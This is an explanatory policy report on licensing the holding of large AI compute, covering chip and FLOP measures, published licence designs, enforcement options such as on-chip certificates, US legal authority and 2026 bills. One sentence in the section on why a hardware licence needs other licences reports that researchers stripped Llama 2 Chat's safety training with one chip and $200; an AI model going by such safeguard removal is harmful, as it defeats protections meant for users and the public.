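# Compute thresholds and safety commitments as conditions for holding large amounts of AI compute

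## What large AI compute is and why governments can control it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and also the chips that supply it. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Several proposals for governing AI would use such a threshold to let a company or country gather a very large stock of AI chips only if it accepts safety duties that others can check, such as securing its models against theft or reporting its largest computing jobs. The permission is a compute licence, and whoever needs one (an AI developer, a cloud company, a state) is a compute holder. The duties are called safe compute practices, a phrase with no settled legal meaning. The United States has already tried versions of this arrangement through its export controls on chips.

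All of this assumes that a government can find out who has the chips and stop someone from having them. A government cannot track or restrict most of what goes into an AI model in this way.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, one chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

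Developers build a cluster by linking thousands of chips with fast networking so that the chips can work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of compute that operates as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A data centre, by contrast, is a place. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. One data centre can therefore hold several clusters, and one cluster can span several data centres. A rule on chip stocks must specify which to count, or an owner could avoid it by splitting a stock among several sites.

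The same chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs so many copies that inference can use as much compute as everything else.

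Two units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a count of FLOP measures the total work in a training run. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster. The relation is that of kilometres to kilometres per hour, and time connects the two:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

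A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, could in theory perform 10^19 operations a second. Real clusters fall well short of that because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) uses roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a public estimate, that of the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some sixteen times as much as the run in the example. Newer runs may well have passed it. To match it in ninety days, a developer would need about 160,000 H100s at the same utilisation, while the original 10,000 would take four years. The number of chips therefore limits how fast a developer can train a model, but not how much compute the run can use in total. In practice, very long runs are limited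 because chips become outdated. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from 2017's V100 onward, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on it. A developer who spent four years on one run would finish it on chips that rivals had already stopped using for frontier models.

Peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, therefore compares different chips at 8-bit precision. It divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, which gives a total in H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.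 The conversion uses chips' specifications, and real performance varies with the task.

### Four properties of compute

Besides compute, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, rated each of these inputs on four properties that make something easier to govern: whether it can be detected, whether people can be denied access to it, whether it can be measured, and whether its supply chain is concentrated. Compute scored high on all four properties, and no other input scored high on any of them.

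Large AI data centres can be detected because they need industrial buildings, heavy cooling and a power connection that requires permits. A regulator enforcing a rule on accumulation can therefore look for holders who never applied, rather than relying only on those who come forward. Epoch AI has no power to demand information, so its researchers track data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that this tracking covered 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. A government that can compel companies to answer should be able to cover more.

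Epoch AI's researchers find data centres below about 100 megawatts (MW) harder to spot, but a site just under that size can hold a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. At that ratio, a 100 MW site would hold nearly 50,000 H100-equivalents, almost five times the cluster in the worked example. Satellite images can therefore help enforce a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips much better than one of tens of thousands. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it.

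Compute is excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using it. Whoever has a chip can cut its power or its network connection, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same computing time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Excludability makes licences enforceable, because a regulator can refuse or withdraw access to hardware more effectively than access to an idea. But the power to exclude lies with whoever physically has the chips, and a government loses most of that power once the chips leave the country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the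 compute in China.

Because compute is quantifiable, legislators can set a numerical threshold for it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking. Sastry and colleagues distinguish this from measuring how much compute went into a particular model, for which methods were not yet fully standard when they wrote. A rule on accumulation needs only the hardware count, which is easier to get, though mainly for the hardware's owner. Epoch AI's outside estimate of Google DeepMind's compute use in December 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator could not enforce a threshold within that range without the company's own records.

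Governments could use the supply chain to act before a buyer accumulates a stock of chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in those chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. A handful of governments could therefore, in principle, track chips from the factory and block deliveries to unlicensed buyers. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90%. Counting AI chips of every type, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had about half of units and just over 66% of computing capacity in late 2025, because Google, Amazon and others now design their own. TSMC still makes those companies' chips.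 Huawei's chips, roughly 6% of the 2025 total, come from a separate manufacturing chain, so a scheme that works through suppliers outside China would do little to control them.

### The stock in 2026

Epoch AI puts total shipments from the top five designers of AI chips at about 20 million as of late 2025. In October 2026 it reported that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents.

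Which data centre is the largest depends on whether size is measured by power or by computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, more than the average electricity draw of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was second with about 946 MW. That month Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the largest by computing capacity, having projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. At that size, and at the utilisation assumed earlier, the ninety-day run in the worked example would take about twenty hours. The largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million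 by the start of 2028.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing time they rent abroad. A licensing scheme that reached only the five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute.

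The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains where their compute comes from.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
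| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If only owners needed a licence, two of the three heaviest users would hardly need one, and the companies that supply their hardware would be responsible for work they do not direct. Epoch AI also estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to ordinary cloud customers and to products such as ad-selection systems, which few people have in mind when they propose safety duties for large chip stocks.

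### Rules on holding, training and release

Debates about compute thresholds often confuse three kinds of rule. A holding rule applies to anyone who has more than a certain amount of hardware, however they use it, and its threshold is most naturally set in chips or FLOP/s. A training rule applies to a developer whose training run exceeds a certain amount of computation, measured in FLOP. A release rule applies when a developer releases a model to customers or the public, and may require safety tests beforehand. At New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, a holding rule based on ownership would apply to Amazon, while training and release rules would apply to Anthropic.

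One law can regulate both holding compute and using it to train models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report it. This rule covered holding compute but required only reporting. The order also set a separate threshold, measured in training compute, above which individual training runs came under scrutiny.

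This report is about compute licences, which set conditions on holding large amounts of compute. Their main attraction is that they take effect before a training run begins, earlier than rules on developing models or deploying them (putting them to use). Sastry and colleagues argue that deployment rules alone cannot prevent the worst harms, because copies of a finished model run on modest hardware, thieves can steal the weights, and a model may do damage inside the company that built it before release. They conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that compute is the most practical input to watch.

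It also covers work that a training threshold misses. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and R&D, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A developer can learn a lot from many small runs that each stay below a FLOP threshold.

Yet a holding rule is not enough on its own. The dangers that worry its supporters come from models, so a legislator who wants to fix the size of a permitted stock has to decide which training run is worrying and then work out how many chips could complete it in, say, three months. The formula above does that conversion, but the regulator must assume a utilisation figure. Most of the duties in a licence also concern what the holder trains and releases. A million chips look much the same from outside whether they are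 training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a regulator who knows only the size of the stock still has to find out what is running on it.

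## How a licence to hold large compute would work

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes the compute licence as a bargain. A company may acquire the chips it needs for a frontier training run only if it submits to government oversight. Two of his models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Belfield calls acquiring that many chips a privilege, though a company inside the United States can currently treat it as an ordinary purchase.

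The licensing scheme has four phases. As models become more capable, each phase tightens a duty that governments had begun to impose by 2024.

Phase 1 covers the decision to train. At first a company only notifies the government of a planned frontier run. Later it must submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already write these. In time the regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects the assessment to add little burden, since companies already consider risks when planning an expensive run. That seems right for submitting a document, but waiting for approval could cost far more, because an idle cluster loses money every day.

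Phase 2 is meant to prevent theft and sabotage. Companies first describe their physical security and cybersecurity to the government, and later have to meet fixed standards. Belfield's example of such standards is a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no company had reached level 3, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which cover attacks by states.

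In phase 3, the government starts overseeing the hardware. Companies report large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs for foreign cloud customers. Auditors of the largest data centres then receive anonymised usage reports. Eventually, inspectors compare those reports with the chips on site and look for tampering.

In phase 4, which covers release, companies share the results of their safety tests, independent bodies run their own, and the regulator may eventually hold a model back until its developer has tested it further, added safeguards or retrained it.

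The threat of losing access to chips backs all four phases, including those that have little to do with hardware. A developer that released a model without permission could find itself unable to get chips for the next one. To apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, the ban on accumulating chips would also have to cover rented ones. The scheme also assumes, as Belfield states openly, that more training compute will keep producing more capable models. If better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites, a company could refuse oversight and lose little.

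### Who would need the licence

A government could license the owner of the chips, the operator of the building or the customer who rents computing time. The published designs differ on which of these to license.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned American policy memo from 2023, comes closest to a pure holding rule. Anyone who gathers more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would need a licence certifying that they have sufficient cybersecurity and will monitor and report any use of the chips for a large training run. A run above 10^27 bit operations (a different unit from FLOP) would need a second licence. Such a run was then just beyond the frontier and cost more than $10 million. Releasing the model would need a third licence, with lighter terms for developers who let users interact with the model than for those who publish its weights, because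 nobody can recall published weights.

Another version of the hardware licence from 2023 sets no fixed threshold for how much hardware requires a licence. The government would track every chip above a certain performance level, such as the one in the October 2022 export controls, and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together. A regulator could then raise the threshold as chips improve, but a company planning a data centre could not tell from the statute alone whether it needed a licence.

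Microsoft proposed licensing data centres in its May 2023 white paper *Governing AI*, when it was already running a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI. The main licence it proposed would cover developing and deploying "highly capable" models, and the data-centre licence would help enforce it. Data-centre operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed sites, their own or someone else's. The proposal also adapts the "know your customer" (KYC) principle, under which banks verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. Operators would check who is using a model in sensitive cases, and might report computing use that looks like a large training run.

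*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence for its stated purpose, and approval would be automatic if the application closely resembles one already licensed.

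ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence, 10^17 FLOP/s, is oddly low relative to its threshold for a training licence, 10^25 FLOP. About 100 H100s reach 10^17 FLOP/s at peak speed, and at 40% utilisation they would need nearly eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would therefore apply to many holders who could not realistically carry out a run that needs a training licence. The low threshold makes it harder to split a large run among small unlicensed sites, but the regulator would have to process many applications from people who pose no such danger.

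A lighter arrangement would regulate access to cloud computing without licensing the owners of chips. Cloud providers would cap each customer's compute and lift the cap only if the customer meets safety conditions. For example, a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit the results of an audit of its model. The provider could cut off access immediately after a violation, whereas a chip delivered to a buyer is hard to get back. But providers earn money from every customer they admit, so the government would have to set the conditions. This arrangement would also miss developers such as Meta and SpaceXAI, which mainly use their own chips.

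| Design | Who needs permission | Trigger | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Frontier developers | Enough chips for a frontier training run | Compliance with all four phases |
| 2023 licence memo | Anyone gathering chips | About 1,000 advanced chips | Cybersecurity, reports of large runs |
| Microsoft | Data-centre operators | Hosting highly capable models | Security, safety architecture, customer checks |
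| ControlAI | Cloud providers and data centres | 10^17 FLOP/s | Hardware tracking, customer checks |
| Conditional cloud access | Cloud customers | A set amount of computing time | Audit results or other safety conditions |

In the three designs with a separate hardware licence, the conditions of that licence mostly concern security and information. The holder must guard against theft, know who is using the chips and, in most versions, report the largest jobs. The licences for training and release set the limits on how dangerous a model may be.

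### Why a hardware licence needs other licences

The 2023 memo calls oversight of hardware necessary but insufficient. It argues that anyone can upload a model anonymously, so a government cannot control the spread of dangerous models unless it knows who is making them. It cannot know that if developers can train on undeclared chips. A hardware licence fixes this by giving the regulator a list of the places where a large training run could happen. But it does not make the runs safe, since a holder with excellent security can still train a dangerous model.

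Some dangerous work would escape the hardware licence. A determined developer could train a model in segments, each below the limits on chips and computation, although this would cost more. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose, needs very little hardware. In 2023 researchers used a single chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. No practical limit on chip stocks could prevent that. The memo therefore recommends reviewing every powerful model before release, however it was trained, and suggests using model size as a simple trigger for review.

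### One applicant from start to finish

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licences for different stages could fit together. Microsoft would hold a licence approving its data centres for training frontier models. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model in one of them, and a third to deploy it. Smith also considers a single licence, granted before development begins, that a developer would have to meet conditions throughout to keep.

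None of the proposals describes every step, but together they cover most of them. Suppose a cloud company wants to install 100,000 H100-class chips and rent them to one developer. It applies for a licence in advance, so that the supplier can check for one before shipping the chips. The application states the number and type of chips, their location, the owner and the intended customer.

The company then has to supply evidence. Inspectors can easily count chips against delivery records. Security is harder to judge because inspectors must assess access controls, staff vetting and the protection of model weights. A site can also pass an inspection despite an undetected weakness. The company also has to show how it will identify its customers and recognise jobs large enough to report.

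A regulator that refuses a licence has to explain why. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of approval rules for AI, point out that American courts strike down agency decisions they find "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency needs evidence for its criteria, must apply them consistently and must give a reasonable basis for finding that an applicant failed to meet them. These requirements are easier to meet for a hardware licence than for a licence to train or release a model. Regulators can write a standard for locks and access logs more confidently than one for dangerous capabilities because, as Smith notes, the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage.

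Once the site is running, the memo's scheme would set two compute thresholds. The owner reports any job above the lower threshold, and nobody may start a job above the higher one without a training licence. The developer submits its risk assessment with the licence application. Auditors check usage reports, and the operator exchanges information about attempted attacks with the developer and the regulator, as Microsoft proposed.

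If an auditor finds that the developer has started a frontier run without notifying anyone, Belfield would halt the run and allow sanctions against both the developer and the data centre, depending on how far each was to blame. A cloud company deceived by its customer might keep its licence on stricter terms, while one that ignored obvious signs might lose it.

Withdrawing a licence is the least developed part of these proposals. The regulator can easily refuse the company more chips, but the 100,000 already installed would have cost $3.4 billion at the H100's launch price, and other customers may depend on the same site. Someone has to decide whether the company must sell the chips, switch them off or restrict them to harmless work. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when, because a company that loses an entitlement can demand a fair procedure.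 They consider the constitutional risk small, but a company with billions at stake would have a strong reason to sue.

### Means of enforcement

The simplest penalties are fines and, in the 2023 memo, criminal charges. A fine has to be very large to deter a company that expects a great commercial advantage from its next model.

Halting chip deliveries avoids this problem, but it works slowly. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year. A company that held a quarter of it, roughly Google's share, and could get no more chips would hold a tenth after one year and 4% after two. Few companies in a race would accept that. But a regulator who wants to stop a particular training run needs a faster method. If such a company could use all of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at once, at 40% utilisation, it could match the estimated training compute of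 Grok 4 in about three days.

One proposal would build the licence into the chip. A small processor on the chip would hold a cryptographically signed digital certificate that the regulator would have to renew periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The chip's manufacturer could administer the system, and the regulator could change the permitted uses by remote update. Unlike a paper licence, this one would stay with the chip if its owner sold it or a smuggler took it abroad.

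Limits on networking are more selective. Chips within an authorised group would communicate at full speed, but their connections to all other chips would be very slow. An owner could use many small groups for ordinary work but could not efficiently combine them to train a frontier model, because that requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Engineers would have to find a speed limit that blocks large training runs without harming other workloads, and better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

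The regulator could also share control with others. Chips would start a very large run only after several parties, such as the government, an independent auditor and an international body, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work similarly. Requiring every signature would prevent any one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let any party block a useful one, and the parties would need to know enough about the run to judge it. A cruder option for emergencies is an offline switch that cuts power to the whole cluster and that hackers cannot reach through a network.

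All the on-chip methods remain speculative. Some could be added to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, but features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with. A remote shutdown system would also create a new danger, because anyone who broke into it could disable a large part of a country's computing. For now, a regulator would have to rely mainly on penalties, deliveries and the cooperation of data-centre operators.

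### What American law allows

In 2024 the legal research institute LawAI examined whether existing American statutes would authorise a scheme covering hardware, creation and release, the same three layers as in the 2023 memo. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government could not build the full scheme without new legislation, though several statutes could support parts of it.

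The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, comes closest to a compute licence. One part allows the President to allocate materials, and LawAI suggests the government could in theory use it to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its licensing requirements. That would be an unprecedented use of a power that no administration has exercised since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI considers it unlikely. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025, so any later use depends on a further renewal.

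Lawyers disagree about how much the Act permits. Executive Order 14110 used the Act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report to the government, and critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. LawAI calls this objection legally dubious. Mark and Scher largely accept it. They think the Act exists to increase supplies and that relying on it for safety rules would be too risky in court. They concede that a government could argue that advanced chips are a scarce material, an argument that does not work for model weights, which anyone can copy. A hardware licence would therefore have a somewhat better legal basis under the Act than rules on models, though still a weak one.

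Export controls already require licences for sending advanced chips to China, but not for installing American chips in Texas. The government could also write safety conditions into its own contracts. The 2023 memo favours this approach because the government is a major customer of the companies that supply AI developers with hardware and cloud services. Those suppliers could pass the conditions on to their customers. LawAI thinks courts would probably accept such conditions, even if the conditions barred contractors from dealing with companies that refuse them. A company could still avoid the conditions by giving up government business and not dealing with government contractors.

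Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would require legislation from Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Licensing frontier AI surely qualifies. A hardware licence is also easier to defend on free speech grounds than other AI rules. Courts have never settled how far the First Amendment protects software or the text that models produce, but Mark and Scher say it does not cover hardware.

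Even with a new law, an agency would need time to write its rules. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a draft, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a second review. By their count, separate approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 if the final review is included. At the recent pace of growth, the largest AI data centre could double in size in that time, so the industry could change greatly before a threshold set through the normal procedure took effect.

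### Bills in Congress in 2026

The 2026 bill most directly aimed at compute would halt construction of new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and protecting workers, communities and the environment.

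Unlike Belfield's bargain, the moratorium would not let a company earn permission by accepting safety duties, because permission depends on a change in the law. The moratorium would not affect compute already installed, so existing holders would keep their lead over newcomers. After the halt, individual sites would have to meet conditions on electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union jobs, but not on securing models or reporting training runs. Enforcement would be closer to that of a licence, since the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

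Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press had described the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried by WRTV as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

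*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July that would instead place duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and report safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire independent auditors, and the Commerce Department would license these auditors rather than the developers. The duties depend on the compute used in training, so the size of a company's chip stock would not trigger them. As of mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*).

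### Privacy, trade secrets and state power

A compute licence would give the government new information about private computing, but a high threshold limits the intrusion because ordinary people don't use thousands of AI chips. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, so they could identify very large customers without reading anyone's data. A lower threshold, such as ControlAI's of about 100 H100s, would intrude on many more organisations that have no plans for frontier training. Inspecting workloads is also more intrusive than counting chips, since the same data centre may hold the data of hospitals, banks or newspapers. A statute could limit what the regulator may ask for, and those limits would matter most for workload inspections.

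Trade secrets are harder to protect. A regulator that received every leading developer's training plans would know more about the frontier than any one company, which would make it an obvious target for spies. An official who left for a competitor could also take valuable knowledge along. Mark and Scher note that American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, and advise the agency to say so when it collects information. The exemption stops rivals from getting the documents by requesting them, but it doesn't protect against hackers or departing officials.

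Collecting less information would do more to protect developers' secrets. Phase 3 of Belfield's scheme includes a check that would show an auditor whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. Phase 1 would reveal much more, because a useful risk assessment describes the capabilities a developer expects and the security around the model. A licence that only covered hardware could avoid most of this exposure. If the regulator also judged training runs, it could not avoid collecting such information and would need to protect its own computers about as well as it expects developers to protect theirs.

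The objection about state power is more fundamental. An agency that decides who may gather chips can favour the government's friends, punish its critics or hold back a whole industry. Large companies might also use the licence to their own advantage. Smith warns that excessively complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. Microsoft, which runs data centres that would need a licence, offered to help governments define the threshold and the licence requirements. Governments need that expertise, but the company advising them would have a direct interest in the rules.

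The choice of agency affects this risk. Smith considers the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls; the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new agency. ControlAI wants an independent commission with members from both parties and staggered terms, so that no President could easily replace all the members at once. But it also suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies it regulates. A few companies own most AI compute, so the regulator could come to depend on them for its funding. ControlAI would also give a board of experts the power to order the shutdown of dangerous models, and its proposal describes no way to appeal such an order.

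Court review, public comment on new rules, an internal inspector and protection for whistleblowers would all make abuse harder, but some of these safeguards conflict with the need for speed. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt licensing from much of the normal rule-making procedure, with exceptions to the law that requires public comment. Those exemptions could help the agency keep up with the industry, but outsiders would have less chance to object before a rule took effect. Congress could reduce the conflict by limiting the fast procedure to technical figures, such as the number of chips that triggers a licence, and keeping the ordinary one for new duties or penalties.

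## What the threshold could measure

A compute licence threshold needs a unit as well as a number, and the published proposals use different units. The 2023 licence memo counts chips, ControlAI counts FLOP/s, and Belfield refers to the training run the chips could carry out. The choice of unit matters because a company can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Northgate is an invented AI developer with the equivalent of 60,000 H100s at three sites. It owns 30,000 H100s at its main site, where it trains its models. It rents 8,700 of Google's TPUv7 chips, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, at a second site for experiments, and 10,000 H100s at a third to serve customers. In this example, a regulator wants to cover every company with at least the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and translates that threshold into six different units.

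| Measure | Threshold | Northgate's figure | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Speed of one cluster | 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | No |
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 48,700 | No |
| All compute owned or rented | 50,000 H100-equivalents | 60,000 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Power for chips at one site | 50 MW | 30 MW | No |
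| Spending on chips and rent | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion after a year | No |

The training figures assume a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, and the power figures allow 1,000 watts per chip. The spending figures combine the H100's launch price with a rent of $1.80 an hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls that rate optimistic. Only one of the six thresholds applies to Northgate, although all six describe the same 50,000 chips.

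### What each measure catches and misses

A training-run threshold counts the operations that go into one model. The developer can estimate the total in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud provider can check it afterwards from the chip-hours it bills, as LawAI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. This measure comes late for a rule on holding chips, because a developer usually has the hardware by the time it plans a run. The total also depends on choices the developer can change. Northgate would cross the threshold if it trained for 160 days instead of 90, or linked all three sites for one 90-day run.

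Some dangerous models need very little training compute. LawAI's article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, also warn that a developer might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training.

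Cluster speed is available earlier. The owner knows it from the design, and an inspector can work it out by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. But it is hard to decide where a cluster ends. If Northgate's three sites had a fast enough connection to count as one system, Northgate's cluster speed would double to 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and it would need a licence. Under a rule that counted only chips in the same building, Northgate would not reach that figure.

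Counting chips is the simplest measure. The seller knows the number when the order arrives, so a regulator can act before delivery. But a count treats old and new chips alike. Heim and Koessler give the speed of Nvidia's older A100 as 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a third of the H100's. A university consortium with 50,000 A100s would need a licence, while Northgate, with almost four times the computing power, would not.

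The total compute a company owns or rents most closely matches the purpose of a holding rule. The company can calculate this total before buying by adding the next order to what it already has. Outsiders can't easily check it, since a chip seller sees only its own sales and a cloud provider only its own customers. A company could also place chips with a subsidiary, so the rule would have to combine businesses under common control. The total also doesn't reflect how the compute is used, so a retailer that used 60,000 H100-equivalents to recommend products would face the same test as Northgate.

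Electricity is easier to observe from outside. Utilities and permit offices often know a site's planned power before any chips arrive. But the amount of computing per megawatt varies a great deal. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 needs roughly 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and the Huawei data centre about 2.1. A 50 MW threshold would therefore allow about 58,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but only 24,000 at Huawei's. A power threshold would also apply to the whole building rather than to each customer. If Northgate's rented chips were in a 200 MW data centre with many tenants, the landlord would be over the threshold and Northgate would not.

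Spending appears in accounts that auditors already examine, but only part of it is known at the time of purchase. Northgate would spend about $1.02 billion on its own chips and $470 million a year on rent, so it would cross the $1.7 billion threshold after about seventeen months without adding any chips. Prices also distort comparisons between companies. Google designs its own chips and does not pay Nvidia's margin on them, so it could hold more computing power than a competitor with the same budget.

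### Number formats, mixed chips and rented chips

Several of these measures also need detailed counting rules. Northgate's main site performs 3 × 10^19 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 6 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers. Under a threshold of 5 × 10^19 that didn't specify the format, Northgate could truthfully report a figure above or below it. Heim and Koessler recommend writing "operations" in the law instead of "floating-point operations", so that it still applies if developers move to another kind of arithmetic. The law would still have to specify how many bits the numbers have.

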